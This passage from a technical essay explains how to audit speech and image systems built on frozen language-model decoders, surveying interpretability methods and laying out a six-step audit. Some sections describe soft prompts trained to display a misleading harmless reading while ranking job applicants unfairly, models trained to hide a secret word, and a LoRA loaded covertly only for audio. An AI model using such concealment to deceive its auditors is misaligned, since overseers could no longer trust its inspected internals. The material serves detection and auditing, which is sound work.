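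Chen and colleagues identified refusals by set phrases, so they counted an assistant as unsafe if it misheard a request and gave an irrelevant answer. This could exaggerate the failures of the weaker systems, but it doesn't undermine DiVA's result. DiVA also gave reasonable answers to ordinary spoken questions, so it wasn't refusing everything.

In *Causal Localization of the Refusal Direction in Audio Language Models*, Foo and Lee (2026) examined which parts of the network refusals of spoken requests depend on. For each layer, they found the direction that separates harmful from harmless requests, removed it from the internal vectors, and measured the change in a refusal score. The score measures how strongly the model favours the typical first words of a refusal over those of a compliant answer. In Qwen2.5-Omni, removing the direction at layer 16 of 28 lowered the score by 7.10, while removing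 it at the projector's output lowered the score by 0.013. Removing a direction found using only written requests had 99% of the effect on spoken ones.

Spoken and written requests therefore seem to rely on much of the same refusal mechanism in the language model. The size of the effect is less certain, because the harmless requests followed fixed templates and the harmful ones didn't. With more natural harmless requests, the drop at layer 16 shrank to 1.79. The encoder's output also matters, since blanking it lowered the score by 4.7.

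They identify one of the five models they analysed, DeSTA2.5-Audio, as having a frozen decoder, and it refused 87% of harmful spoken requests. But its decoder also receives a written transcript of the recording, so the text may have triggered the refusals. DiVA's decoder gets no transcript, which makes DiVA the better test of whether projected vectors can trigger refusals on their own.

Even perfect response matching would make the decoder refuse a spoken request only if it already refuses the transcript. If a request is harmful only because of who is speaking or how they say it, and the transcript leaves that out, nothing in the training would lead the decoder to refuse it. VoiceBench's harmful requests and Foo and Lee's recordings were both synthetic speech, so they don't show how reliably the decoder refuses when a human voice is hesitant, accented or noisy.

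## Reading what the encoder tells the language model

When a frozen decoder answers a question about a particular photograph, it gets all its information about that photograph from the projected vectors. An auditor who stores those vectors along with the text therefore has the decoder's complete input and doesn't need the image or the encoder. In designs like Flamingo, image information enters through inserted layers at many depths rather than at a single point.

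The vectors are easy to store. An image cut into 24 by 24 patches gives 576 vectors, or about 2.4 million numbers for a decoder with embeddings of 4,096. At 16 bits each, these numbers fit in less than five megabytes. Working out what the vectors mean is much harder, because nothing in training requires them to make sense to a person.

### Nearest-token reading

The simplest method looks for the vocabulary entry closest to each projected vector. For a vector v and token embeddings eᵢ, it picks the token with the highest cosine similarity:

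cos(v, eᵢ) = (v · eᵢ) / (‖v‖ ‖eᵢ‖)

Some researchers don't divide by the lengths, which favours tokens with long embeddings. Either way, each vector is matched to one word or word piece, or to a short list of the closest few.

Kumar and colleagues tried nearest-token reading on SLAM-ASR. In their example, a speaker says "yes, that would be" and reads out a string of digits. The nearest tokens were mostly junk, including the fragment "uto" many times, the programming keyword "typeof" and the German word "Jahr". Yet the system got only 13.8% of words wrong on test calls from the same collection. The vectors must have carried the words in a form the decoder could use but nearest-token reading couldn't detect.

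Kumar and colleagues see the gibberish as a sign that the projector may have learned a spurious correlation instead of a real alignment between speech and text. They also found that training the decoder with LoRA made the nearest tokens much more readable, such as "Yes", "Three" and a long run of "Five", and they question whether freezing the decoder is a good idea. SLAM-ASR's poor results on unfamiliar recordings suggest that its projector learned something narrow. But the gibberish adds little evidence for this, because the decoder's induction heads can copy from a recording even if the recording's vectors don't resemble word embeddings at the input.

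### A readable text can be false

Gibberish at least warns the auditor that the method has failed. A fluent reading gives no such warning, and Khashabi, Lyu and colleagues (2021), in *Prompt Waywardness*, showed that it can be completely wrong. They trained soft prompts for five text-classification tasks on GPT-2, while also pulling each prompt towards a text of their choice:

loss = task loss + γ × (average squared distance from the chosen text's embeddings)

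With γ = 0.01, they did this for 62 texts unrelated to the tasks. About half were instructions for other tasks, and the rest were random sentences from a large text collection. On average, the nearest-token reading had a 94% word overlap with the chosen text, and accuracy was less than 2% below that of an unconstrained prompt of the same length. One prompt sorted news articles by topic with 89.2% accuracy, although its nearest tokens spelled out an instruction to combine two facts into a conclusion, with every word intact. Another prompt graded film reviews about as well as an unconstrained prompt, although its nearest tokens formed a line of computer code.

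Prompts that read as a correct description of the task lost about 1.6% of their accuracy, compared with 1.4% for prompts that read as irrelevant text. So how a prompt read had almost no connection with its effect.

Counting bits helps explain why this is possible. Naming one token out of 32,000 takes about 15 bits, while a vector of 4,096 numbers at 16 bits each takes 65,536. A vector reads as "cat" whenever it is closer to "cat" than to any other token, so a vast number of different vectors do. Most of a vector's bits may make no difference to the output, but a network with dozens of layers can respond to many differences between vectors that share a nearest token. The problem seems to be worse in larger models. On one sentiment task, forcing the prompt to read as an unrelated text lowered accuracy by 1.2% in the smallest GPT-2 and by 0.2% in the largest.

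Khashabi and colleagues imagine a company that sells a soft prompt for ranking job applications. The company shows its customers a harmless reading of the prompt, but the prompt disadvantages a minority group. Nobody in these studies has tried this with an encoder, but the extra loss term would also work in a projector's training, and some builders already use a similar one for good reasons. Gopal and colleagues, for example, pull their projected speech vectors towards the transcript's token embeddings. If such a system's vectors read well, that may only show that the extra term worked. The same doubt applies to projectors like ALIGNVLM's, which build every vector out of token embeddings, when an auditor looks at only the few words with the largest weights.

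### LatentLens: comparing vectors with words in context

A token has one embedding in the lookup table, but inside the decoder its vector changes with the sentence around it. Krojer and colleagues built LatentLens on the idea that projected vectors should be compared with these contextual vectors. It works as follows:

1. Run about three million short descriptions of picture regions, such as "stone tower with gold clocks", through the language model.
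2. Store the internal vector at each word for eight different layers, keeping at most 20 examples per token and layer, together with the description it came from.
3. Run an image through the full system and take the vector at one patch's position, either at the input or after any layer.
4. Find the five stored vectors with the highest cosine similarity, from whichever layer, and return their words and descriptions.

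The first two steps take about 13 hours for each language model, and the result fills 26 gigabytes. After that, a search takes about 29 milliseconds per image.

Krojer and colleagues compared LatentLens with nearest-token reading and with LogitLens, an older method that applies the decoder's final step to an intermediate vector and lists the highest-scoring tokens. They compared the methods on 15 systems. Nine connected a frozen encoder to a frozen decoder through a trained projector, and six were published models such as LLaVA and Qwen2-VL.

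| Method | What it compares the vector with | Vectors judged interpretable, % |
|---|---|---|
| LatentLens | Words in context, from eight layers | 68 |
| Nearest-token reading | The table of token embeddings | 32 |
| LogitLens | The decoder's output scores | 24 |

LogitLens does badly partly because it is built to show which token comes next. For a patch with the written word "couch", it returned "potato", while LatentLens returned "couch".

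In the nine frozen systems, LatentLens gave interpretable results for mostly 60% to 85% of vectors at every layer. The published models varied far more, from 86% for a 7-billion-weight version of Molmo to 33–35% for two models with more than 30 billion weights. The results of nearest-token reading depended heavily on the decoder. At the input, it gave interpretable words for 34% to 62% of vectors in systems built on OLMo, but for fewer than 20% in those built on Qwen2.

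The results also help explain why the older method, nearest-token reading, fails. Even at the input, projected image vectors were most similar to word vectors from the decoder's middle layers, often layer 8 or 16. Nearest-token reading compares them only with layer 0, so it misses the closest matches. This fits Ye and colleagues' finding that speech works better when training aligns it with text halfway up the decoder instead of at the input.

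### What "interpretable" means here

The 68% figure depends on a generous definition of "interpretable". GPT-5 judged each vector using the image, with a red box around the patch and its eight neighbours, and the five words that a method had returned. A vector counted as interpretable if at least one of those words named something visible in the box, described a related idea such as "peaceful", or named something elsewhere in the picture. Roughly 65% to 75% of LatentLens's matches named something visible in the box.

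With five chances and such loose criteria, some words will fit by luck. After only 100 training steps, when the projector had learned almost nothing, the judge rated about 12% of vectors interpretable. The 68% score is well above this rough baseline.

Krojer and colleagues checked the judge by labelling 1,020 cases themselves. They agreed with it 84.4% of the time, with a kappa of 0.68, where 0 is the agreement expected from chance and 1 is perfect agreement. That's decent, although the labellers had also designed the method.

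The judge compares the words with the picture, but an auditor wants to know what is in the vector. If the encoder mistakes a cat for a dog, a perfect reading of the vector would be "dog", and the judge would mark it as a failure. This is a problem for an audit because the auditor hopes to catch the encoder's errors, and a mismatch between the reading and the picture could mean that either the encoder or the reading is wrong.

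The closest match may also be quite far away. In several of the systems, typical cosine similarities at layer 16 were around 0.15 to 0.2 for one group of vectors and 0.35 to 0.4 for another. The squared cosine is the share of a vector's squared length that lies along its neighbour's direction, so even at 0.4 that share is only 16%.

Readings change with details of training that shouldn't matter. When Krojer and colleagues retrained one projector with a different random seed, only about half of the five nearest words stayed the same, though the new ones had similar meanings. They also trained a projector not to write captions but to answer only "top" or "bottom" when asked where an object was. The interpretable share fell by 34 points, and the few words that still counted as interpretable were generic, like "upper" and "background". LatentLens may therefore work well because training on captions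 leads the projector to produce vectors that words can describe. It may not work for projectors trained on sensor records or medical scans, particularly as its stored descriptions are of everyday scenes.

Krojer and colleagues say they did not study whether the readings affect what the system does. A vector can resemble the representation of "clocks" in a sentence even if the decoder does not use the vector, or uses some other part of it.

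### Sink, dead and alive vectors

Fan, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *What Do Visual Tokens Really Encode?*, did test what happens when vectors are missing. Their tool, EmbedLens, is nearest-token reading with the five closest tokens, and their main test system was LLaVA-1.5-7B, whose decoder is fine-tuned. They sorted its projected vectors into three groups:

- *Sink vectors* are almost identical from one image to the next. Some of them attract a lot of attention inside the decoder.
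- *Dead vectors*, about 30% of the total, also hardly vary between images, but they get little attention. They read as punctuation or fragments of words.
- *Alive vectors*, about 60%, differ between images and lie closer to the text embeddings.

Removing all the dead vectors raised the average score on a set of image benchmarks from 52.7 to 53.7. Removing the same number of other vectors at random lowered it to 50.1. Removing the sinks made no difference. These are causal results, because the weights and questions stayed the same and only the vectors changed.

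An auditor can conclude little when vectors read as gibberish. Vectors that read as fragments turned out to be disposable in LLaVA but held the entire transcript in SLAM-ASR. An auditor can distinguish these cases only by removing or changing the vectors.

Fan and colleagues scored their readings much more strictly than Krojer and colleagues did. For each patch inside a labelled object's outline, they checked whether the object's name was among the five nearest tokens. It was for about 2% of the patches at the input and about 10% after the seventh layer. Krojer and colleagues got 32% with essentially the same method but looser scoring. The two studies also used different models and images, but much of the difference must come from what each accepted as a match, so a percentage of "interpretable" vectors means little without the scoring rule.

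One vector can also hold several facts. Fan and colleagues drew single objects small enough to fit in one patch. The model recognised only six of the 30 objects, but for five of those six it also gave the right colour and number. An auditor who reads such a vector as "bus" misses that it also encodes the colour yellow and the number one. When the object and its background had different colours, the model often named the background's colour, which the auditor could not have predicted from the word "bus" either.

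### Getting a model to describe a soft prompt

A single word is a poor summary of a vector, and a list of separate words is a poor summary of a whole sequence. Researchers working on soft prompts have tried to get sentences instead. Ramati, Gottesman and Geva (2024), in *Eliciting Textual Descriptions from Representations of Continuous Prompts*, introduced a method called InSPEcT, which uses the model's own ability to write:

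1. Run the model on the soft prompt and save the internal vectors at one layer.
2. Start a second run with a text that lists descriptions of several other tasks, followed by placeholders where the next description should go.
3. Overwrite the placeholders' internal vectors with the saved ones.
4. Let the model continue the text.

One description of a prompt trained to sort news articles was "Identify the topic of this article: technology, business, sports, world", which is correct. The descriptions improved as the prompts got better at their tasks, and longer prompts gave better descriptions than short ones. Ramati and colleagues left out one of the five tasks, sorting questions by the kind of answer they need, because both the prompts and the descriptions were too poor.

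Ramati and colleagues also used the method to look for unwanted shortcuts. In a well-known dataset about whether one sentence follows from another, certain words go with certain answers. They used the second run to ask which features the prompt used. When one of these words appeared in the output, predictions made with the prompt tended to be biased in the matching direction, and when none appeared, there was no bias on average. The correlation was strong, but they didn't edit the prompts to see whether removing the feature would remove the bias.

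Kongsomjit, Goyal and Whitehill (2026), in *Learning to Translate from Soft to Hard LLM Prompts*, report that in later tests InSPEcT produced nonsense for most choices of the layer to copy from and the layer to copy into. An 8-billion-weight Llama model has 1,024 such pairs, and picking a good one requires soft prompts whose tasks are already known.

Kongsomjit and colleagues instead trained a translator, a copy of the same Llama model fine-tuned with LoRA on pairs of soft prompts and written task descriptions. To test a description, they gave it to the original model as an ordinary prompt and measured how well the model did the task. The translator's descriptions kept 32% of the soft prompt's performance, compared with 13% for InSPEcT's. Selection contributed to the translator's score, since they generated ten descriptions for each prompt and kept the one that worked best on labelled examples.

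The translator's descriptions performed nearly as well as the true ones, so the 32% is less damning than it looks. The soft prompts seem to contain much that even a correct task description leaves out, perhaps including the expected form of the answer. Kongsomjit and colleagues acknowledge that their translator describes the task but not how the prompt solves it. For an audit, how the prompt solves the task may be the important part, because a description such as "ranks job applications" would not reveal that the prompt ranks them unfairly.

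The translator can also produce fluent descriptions that are wrong. Given a prompt for grading film reviews on a five-point scale, it described a task of sorting tweets into invitations, requests to retweet and general information. A reader who didn't already know the answer couldn't have detected the error from the wording.

These studies did not test either method on projected vectors. Someone could train a similar translator on pairs of projected vectors and captions, but it would be specific to one decoder and one projector, and it could learn to write likely captions from whichever features are easy to detect in the vectors.

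### What readability costs

If readings of trained vectors are unreliable, a builder might try to train vectors that are readable from the start. *Towards Interpretable Soft Prompts* (Patel, Wang and colleagues, 2025) splits this aim into two requirements. A reading is *faithful* if its words would have the same effect as the vectors they stand for. It is *scrutable* if a person can make sense of it, which the paper approximates by the probability a language model assigns to the text.

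The main experiments used prompts made of real words, which made faithfulness automatic, and added a reward for more probable text. On film reviews, with a small GPT-2 model, the best five-word prompt without this reward was "Role Owner Media Widget profoundly", which was 81% accurate. With a small reward, it was "Buffer Response Pattern Cache absolutely", which was 71% accurate. When the search optimized only for probable text, it ignored the task, and accuracy was 50%, the same as guessing, as expected.

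Patel and colleagues call this a fundamental trade-off between readability and performance, but their evidence is too weak to support that claim. It comes from small models, and their readability score didn't reliably measure readability. The 71% prompt is no easier to understand than the 81% one, and a longer prompt reached a good score by repeating "Site", "Manager" and "State". People can write clear prompts that work, so the search may just have been bad at finding them.

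Still, Khashabi and colleagues got fluent readings for a loss of less than 2% of accuracy, while Patel and colleagues lost ten points and didn't get sensible text. The experiments differ in many ways, but one difference matters most. Patel and colleagues used the words themselves as the input, whereas Khashabi and colleagues let the vectors move freely inside each word's region, so the reading didn't have to be true. Vectors can be made readable with little loss of accuracy when nothing forces the reading to be faithful, so a small loss doesn't show that the reading is faithful.

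### Models that answer questions about vectors

Two newer kinds of tool use a trained language model to interpret the vectors for the auditor. In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned copies of a language model to answer questions about internal vectors taken from the original. Each copy, or oracle, receives the vectors at placeholder positions around its second layer, followed by a question such as whether the text was positive. The training set had about a million examples, all from text.

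The hardest tests used models that other researchers had trained to hide information. One set gave hints about a secret word without ever saying it. The oracle named the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier method that uses the model's internals. That is impressive because the oracle had never trained on such models, but it was still wrong about four times in five.

Training the oracle on the suspect model itself can make the oracle worse. In *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read*, Bersia and Gaintseva (2026) ran a similar game with five secret words. In the condition with the clearest effect, an oracle trained on the ordinary model named the secret word 94% of the time, compared with 71% for an oracle trained on a model with a different secret and 35% for one trained on a model with the same secret. A simple classifier could still find the word in that last oracle's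 internal vectors, so the information had reached the oracle, which failed to report it. An auditor therefore can't conclude that a model has no secret because an oracle fails to find one.

Natural language autoencoders explain a model's internal vectors without being given a question (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues at Anthropic, *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, 2026). One model turns an internal vector h into a written explanation, and a second turns the explanation back into a vector ĥ. Training minimizes ‖h − ĥ‖². In three Claude models, the reconstructed vectors captured about 60% to 80% of the variation in the originals.

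In *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, Šekrst and Geld (2026) object that good reconstruction shows only that the text contains enough information to pick out the vector. An explanation could identify a vector without describing it, as a number plate identifies a car. Munigety (2026), in *From Correlation to Cause*, notes that the original paper found verifiably false claims about the model's input, at a rate that didn't fall with training. General themes were more reliable than specific details, and claims that recurred at neighbouring positions were more reliable than isolated ones.

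Both tools might be able to read projected vectors, or at least the decoder's internal vectors at the image positions, but they were trained on text. Before relying on either tool, an auditor would have to test it on images with known contents, using both a projector trained to hide something and one that wasn't.

### From a reading to a finding

The strongest result for autoencoders came from changing the model's internal state. When Claude was about to write a rhyme, the explanation mentioned a plan to end the line with "rabbit". As Šekrst and Geld recount, the researchers changed "rabbit" to "mouse" in the explanation, converted both versions back into vectors, and added the difference to the model's internal state. The line then ended in "mouse" about half the time. The change had the predicted effect often enough to count as evidence for the explanation.

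Without such a test, even a very clear reading can mislead. Munigety looked for features in a small GPT-2 model that responded to particular names, using a task in which the model must complete a sentence with the right name. Removing one feature weakened the model's preference for the matching name, but removing all fifteen left it correct on 98% of the prompts. Features that responded more selectively to one name tended to have less effect, with a correlation of −0.56. Fifteen features in one small model are too few to establish a general rule, but the result is a good reason not to rank readings by how striking they look.

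So the words that any one of these methods produces are not enough to support an audit finding. A LatentLens match, a translated description or an oracle's answer is a good reason to examine certain vectors first, and a theme that appears in several methods' results is a better one. We can conclude almost nothing from a blank or garbled result, because SLAM-ASR's vectors and Bersia and Gaintseva's secrets both produced such results. Fan and colleagues' removal tests can support a finding without anyone interpreting the vectors, but only a finding about which vectors matter.

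To show that a system's output depended on particular content, an auditor needs to both read the vectors and intervene on them. Suppose a system refuses to describe a kitchen photograph, and LatentLens returns "knife" for a few patches. If replacing the vectors for those patches with ones from an empty worktop ends the refusal, and replacing the same number elsewhere doesn't, the auditor can report that the refusal depended on those patches. Before reporting that it depended on the knife, the auditor should also show that knife vectors from other photographs bring the refusal back and that spoon vectors don't.

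## How to audit such a system, step by step

An auditor can work through the six checks below in order. Those that take the least work come first, and they make the later results easier to interpret. For example, it is hard to trace errors on recordings to the encoder without knowing which decoder was running.

| Step | What it can establish | What failure looks like | Access needed |
|---|---|---|---|
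| 1. Verify the decoder | The system runs the published weights | Hashes differ, or text outputs diverge by more than rounding explains | Weight files, or outputs with their random seeds |
| 2. Record the encoder and projector | Later tests apply to the system in use | Unknown origin, or files that have changed since the tests | Files and training records |
| 3. Remove, blank or scramble the input | Answers depend on the input | Scores hardly fall | Ability to submit inputs, and ideally token probabilities |
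| 4. Compare with equivalent text | The decoder gets the same content from both | Different answers to the same content | As in step 3, plus a text-only route to the decoder |
| 5. Try unfamiliar and degraded inputs | Where the agreement breaks down | Errors rise faster than in the text version | Inputs from the place of use |
| 6. Change projected vectors | Which content caused an answer | The predicted change doesn't occur, or random changes have the same effect | Ability to store and overwrite the vectors |

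### Step 1: verify the decoder

A hash, or checksum, is a short string computed from a file. In practice, any change to the file changes the hash. The auditor should check the hashes of the weights, the configuration and the tokenizer (the program that cuts text into tokens), because a change to any of them can alter the output. *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) describes a format that lists the hashes of all these files so that the publisher can sign the whole list.

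A mismatch with the published weights doesn't prove tampering, because many operators run a compressed copy of them. *What You Sign Is Not What You Run* (2026) describes attempts to rebuild such copies from their stated source releases. For one file, four honest rebuilds gave three different results, and none matched the published copy. The model cards left out details of the conversion, such as the number format used for each weight matrix. An auditor who finds a compressed decoder should ask for those settings, or treat the decoder as a different model and test it again.

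The server may also be running a different file from the correct one on disk, so the auditor should send the same text-only requests to the system and to a clean copy of the decoder, then compare the answers. They don't have to be identical, because even a fixed model can vary. In *Seal, Then Sample* (2026), only 16 of 20 repeated runs of one fixed model on the same input matched the first run token for token. The programmer Simon Willison quotes the company Thinking Machines, which explains that servers process requests in batches and that results change with the batch size, which varies with the load.

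*DiFR* (2025) introduces a test that allows for this noise. A trusted copy of the model predicts each token using the same random seed as the server, and the tester measures how far the server's tokens diverge from the predictions. The test distinguished a model compressed to 4 bits from the original almost perfectly within 300 output tokens. It requires the seeds but not the server's weights.

Text-only requests can't reveal a LoRA that the operator loads only when a recording arrives. To rule that out, the auditor can store the projected vectors from some real requests, along with the surrounding text, and run them through the clean decoder. The next-token probabilities should match the server's apart from rounding. If they don't, either the server's decoder has changed or it received input that the auditor doesn't have.

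### Step 2: record where the encoder and projector came from

Replacing the encoder or projector can change every answer about a recording without changing the decoder's hash. You also can't tell from the product name which parts the builder trained. Fixie AI has trained its Ultravox speech models in at least three ways. For version 0.2, according to its *Model Card for Ultravox*, it trained the projector and then fine-tuned the language model with LoRA. For version 0.3, it trained only the projector. For version 0.6, it trained the projector and fine-tuned the Whisper encoder, but kept the language model frozen.

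The encoder in version 0.6 shouldn't match the public Whisper release, and a projector usually has no public original to match. For these parts, a hash can show only that the files are the ones somebody tested earlier. The auditor also needs to know what training data and targets the builder used, since a projector trained only on transcripts may ignore instructions. The auditor should also record the preprocessing, including the audio sampling rate or the image size.

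The G7 Cybersecurity Working Group's *Linee guida G7 12 maggio 2026 trasparenza componenti sistemi di IA* (2026) sets out minimum contents for an AI "bill of materials", a list of what a system is made of. For each model, the list gives the producer, version, hash, training methods and any earlier model it derives from. For the whole system, it gives the components and the flow of data between them. An encoder, projector and decoder would fit this format well, but the guidance is voluntary and doesn't prescribe any test of how the parts behave together.

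Billa recommends comparing a speech model with a transcript pipeline built on the same language model, using tests that include noisy recordings and tasks where tone of voice matters. In *All That Glitters Is Not Audio*, Foo, Yang and colleagues (2026) recommend that developers always report scores with and without the audio.

### Step 3: test whether the answers depend on the input

Foo and colleagues tested eight audio models on three multiple-choice benchmarks. Without audio, the models kept 60% to 72% of their normal accuracy on average. These figures overstate how much the models could answer from the text, because guessing alone gets about 25% right. On MMAU, average accuracy was 68.6% with audio and 44.6% without. Subtracting 25 points from both leaves 43.6 and 19.6, so the models kept about 45% of what they achieved beyond guessing. On the other two benchmarks, the same calculation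 gives 29% and 42%.

If the decoder is frozen, it should score the same without projected vectors as the original text model, so the blind test is also a second check on step 1. One of the eight models was DeSTA2.5-Audio, and *DeSTA2.5-Audio* (2025) reports that its audio encoder and language model were both frozen. Without audio, it scored 28.1% on MMAU, close to the original language model's 28.4%. On MMAU-Pro, however, it scored 31.3% and the original scored 20.3%. Changed weights can't explain this gap because the language model was frozen, so the prompts or the scoring must have differed. The original model scored below chance, which suggests that many of its answers didn't name a valid option.

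Removing the input also shortens the sequence, so the auditor should try replacements that keep its length. Each has a weakness:

- *Blank input*, such as silence or a grey image, can affect answers by itself. *When Silence Matters* (2025) sets out a way to measure this, by adding silence or noise to questions that need no audio.
- *Noise* can disrupt the decoder more than a missing input would, as the noise picture did in the mathematics tests of Chudoba and colleagues.
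- *Mismatched input*, taken from another example, looks realistic but may accidentally fit the question.
- *Scrambled input* keeps the pieces and destroys their order, so it tests only whether the order matters.

The auditor should look at the answers as well as the score. In *BEANS-Next and ROOTS* (2026), a study of animal sounds, two text models received no audio and had to say whether each of 2,000 recordings contained a bird. They answered "Yes" every time and scored 50%, about what random guessing would score. *Seeing without Looking* (2026) gave five image models an "unknown" option, and none chose it when the image was missing. A system like that will answer confidently when a camera or microphone fails.

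A model can answer easy questions correctly without relying on the encoder's output. In *Can Vision-Language Models Truly Understand Images?* (2026), models averaged over 95% on questions about ordinary scenes even when the pictures were replaced with noise. They did much worse on pictures that contradicted common sense. An audit should therefore include inputs for which the most likely guess is wrong.

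### Visual information gain: a model for these tests

Ge, Li and Qiu (2026), in *What Does the Visual Encoder Buy?*, measure the contribution of an image without relying on a benchmark. They take text that belongs with an image, such as an answer about a scanned page, and compute the model's average loss per token three times. The model receives the real image, then the same image with its patches shuffled, then a uniform grey one. The losses give three quantities:

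total gain = L(grey) − L(real)

global information = L(grey) − L(shuffled)

layout information = L(shuffled) − L(real)

The total gain is exactly the sum of global information and layout information. Global information is what the patches provide in any order, including their colours and textures. Layout information comes from how the patches are arranged, which matters for reading.

They compared two versions of a decoder with 323 million weights on scanned documents. One received image patches through a simple linear map, and the other had a frozen pretrained encoder, SigLIP 2:

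| Version | Loss, grey | Loss, shuffled | Loss, real | Global | Layout |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear map only | 1.62 | 1.58 | 1.52 | 0.04 | 0.06 |
| Frozen encoder and projector | 1.75 | 1.62 | 0.92 | 0.13 | 0.70 |

A layout gain of 0.70 means that putting the patches in the right order makes each correct token about twice as probable on average (e^0.70 ≈ 2.0). Accuracy on digits in the answers is consistent with this. With the encoder, the model ranked the right digit token first 89.9% of the time when given the real page and 62.4% when given a grey one. Without the encoder, the real page improved accuracy over the grey one by only 2 to 3 percentage points.

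A falling training loss is poor evidence that a system uses its images. In the same study, the loss of the version without an encoder fell by 0.83 on documents between 1 billion and 40 billion training tokens. Replacing the page with grey never raised the loss by more than 0.11, so nearly all of the improvement came from predicting the language better.

Ge and colleagues trained their decoders, so their figures don't describe a frozen one. Training also complicates their measure, because a decoder that has learned to rely on images predicts worse without them. This raises its total gain even if it extracts nothing more from the image, so they advise against comparing total gains between models. With a frozen decoder, an auditor can avoid part of this problem by adding a fourth condition with no projected vectors. The loss in that condition depends only on the original model and the text,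 so it is the same whichever encoder the builder attaches.

A similar test for audio cuts the recording into fragments. Foo and colleagues found that among questions the models could answer only with audio, 3% to 4% needed more than one fragment. But they counted one fragment as enough if the model answered correctly with any of the fragments it was given separately. A model that made a separate random guess among four options for each of five fragments would be right at least once 76% of the time, so the share of questions that need more than one fragment is probably higher.

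### Step 4: compare each input with its text equivalent

*Closing the Gap Between Text and Speech Understanding in LLMs* (Cuervo, Seto and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes two ways a speech model can depart from the original text model. *Forgetting* is the KL divergence between the original and adapted models' next-token probabilities when both read text. *Misalignment* is the divergence between the adapted model's probabilities for text and for the equivalent speech. Freezing the decoder makes forgetting zero on the text-only path, so the auditor only needs to measure misalignment. Across the models trained for the paper, whose decoders weren't frozen, misalignment alone accounted for about 75% of the variation in scores on spoken questions.

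Auditors without access to probabilities can compare answers, but they must compare them question by question, because the difference in overall accuracy can understate how often the input form matters. In *Geometric Alignment without Functional Equivalence*, Hsu, Tian and colleagues (2026) gave Qwen2.5-Omni, whose decoder isn't frozen, 1,000 reasoning questions as both text and speech. It answered 233 correctly only from text and 107 correctly only from speech. Accuracy therefore differed by 12.6 points, but the input form changed whether the answer was right on 34% of the questions. The gap also varied by task. Accuracy was the same for both forms on navigation puzzles, but fell from 89.6% with text to 52.0% with speech on puzzles about chains of liars.

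The text version has to use the same language model as the system being audited. Billa compared Ultravox 0.6 with transcript pipelines on a test of common sense. Agreement (kappa) was 0.65 when the pipeline used a different language model and 0.78 when it used the same one. On sorting news by topic, agreement with the matched pipeline was 0.93. When both systems were wrong, they chose the same wrong topic 96% of the time, and 81% of these shared errors occurred even though the transcript was correct. Those errors came from the language model, so changing how the encoder processes speech would not fix them.

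The auditor can compare the system's answer to a spoken request with the decoder's answers to two text versions, one transcribed by a person and one by a speech recogniser. The first comparison shows what the system loses by taking speech instead of text, and the second shows whether simply passing the recogniser's text to the decoder would lose less. The auditor should include requests that the decoder ought to refuse, since it may refuse them as text but not as speech. For images, the text version is a written description, so a disagreement may mean only that the description left something out.

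### Step 5: try unfamiliar and degraded inputs

The auditor should repeat the comparison under worse conditions. When background voices were as loud as the speaker, Billa's Whisper pipeline lost 0.5 to 4.2 points of accuracy on three tasks, while the speech models lost 3.9 to 12.7 points on two of them.

Besides the conditions that SLAM-ASR handled poorly, useful variations include a different microphone, accents missing from the training data and, for images, ordinary file compression. The auditor should increase each one gradually to find where the agreement fails. Averages can hide missing answers as well as runaway ones. In *BEANS-Next and ROOTS*, one audio model gave a number for only 1.8% of the recordings whose pitch it had to estimate, so its average error left out nearly all of them.

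### Step 6: change a vector and predict the result

The auditor can test an interpretation by replacing vectors, as in the kitchen photograph example, and should write down the expected answer before running the test. If the decoder is an open model, the auditor can run the test with stored vectors, without access to the operator's server.

The prediction matters because plausible changes can have the wrong effect. When Hsu and colleagues adjusted speech vectors at the input to match the averages and spread of text vectors, accuracy fell from 62.3% to 46.8%.

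A large drop in accuracy can also have more than one explanation. Billa erased 159 directions associated with the transcript's first word from Ultravox's internal vectors. Accuracy on sorting news into four topics fell from 82.9% to 0.0%, while erasing 159 random directions lowered it only to 78.9%. Billa concludes that the model needs its internal representation of the text. But a model that had lost only the content could still guess, and would be right about a quarter of the time. A score of zero suggests that the model stopped producing valid answers, perhaps because the erasure continued while it was writing. Replacing one word's vectors with another's is a better test, because the expected result is a specific new answer rather than a failure.

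### A worked example

Suppose a railway company wants to check a telephone assistant that sells tickets. The supplier says the assistant combines a published 8-billion-parameter decoder with a fine-tuned speech encoder and a projector trained by response matching.

1. The decoder's hashes match the release. Stored vectors from 50 calls give the same probabilities on a clean copy, apart from rounding.
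2. The encoder's hash differs from the public version, as expected. The auditor records the hashes of both trained parts and notes that the training recordings were all of people reading aloud.
3. On 100 silent calls, the assistant offers a ticket for the most popular route 40 times. The supplier adds a check that ends silent calls.
4. The auditor picks 300 calls at random from the past month, one per caller, and has people transcribe them. The assistant chooses the same ticket from the recording as from the transcript every time.
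5. On 300 further calls made from station platforms, it chooses a different ticket nine times, usually because it confuses "fifteen" with "fifty".
6. For those nine calls, the auditor replaces the vectors around the number with ones from a clear recording of the right number. Seven of the answers become correct, while replacing other vectors corrects none.

The 300 agreements in step 4 don't show that the assistant never disagrees with the transcript. If the true rate of disagreement is p, the chance of finding none in n independent tests is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 0.05 gives the 95% upper bound:

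p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

For 300 tests the bound is about 1%, and for 3,000 it is about 0.1%. At 100,000 calls a month, even 0.1% could mean 100 wrong tickets. The tests also have to be independent. Thirty calls from each of ten people would be much weaker evidence, because a voice that causes one error will probably cause more.

The bound applies only to calls like those in the sample. It limits the average error rate over last month's mix of callers, so the assistant could fail on every call from a group that makes up less than 1% of them. The 3% error rate on platforms is consistent with the bound if platform calls are rare. If the company opens the service to tourists, the mix changes and the bound no longer applies. It also doesn't cover a caller who searches for a recording that produces a wrong answer, since that person isn't choosing calls at random. If the supplier updates the projector,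 the auditor has to repeat steps 2 to 6.

### Whether this is easier than auditing a fine-tuned model

A frozen decoder helps mainly because the auditor can reuse earlier tests. Once step 1 has confirmed that the decoder is unchanged, published tests of it on text still describe the system's text-only behaviour, provided the prompts and serving conditions are the same. If the decoder has been fine-tuned, those tests were run on a different model, and somebody has to repeat any that matter. Some of these, such as specialist searches for dangerous behaviour, take weeks.

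Failures are also easier to trace when the decoder is frozen. If it answers a recording and its transcript differently, with the same instruction and settings, the difference must come from the projected vectors. Fine-tuning may change how the decoder handles both, so the auditor of a fine-tuned system has to measure forgetting as well as misalignment.

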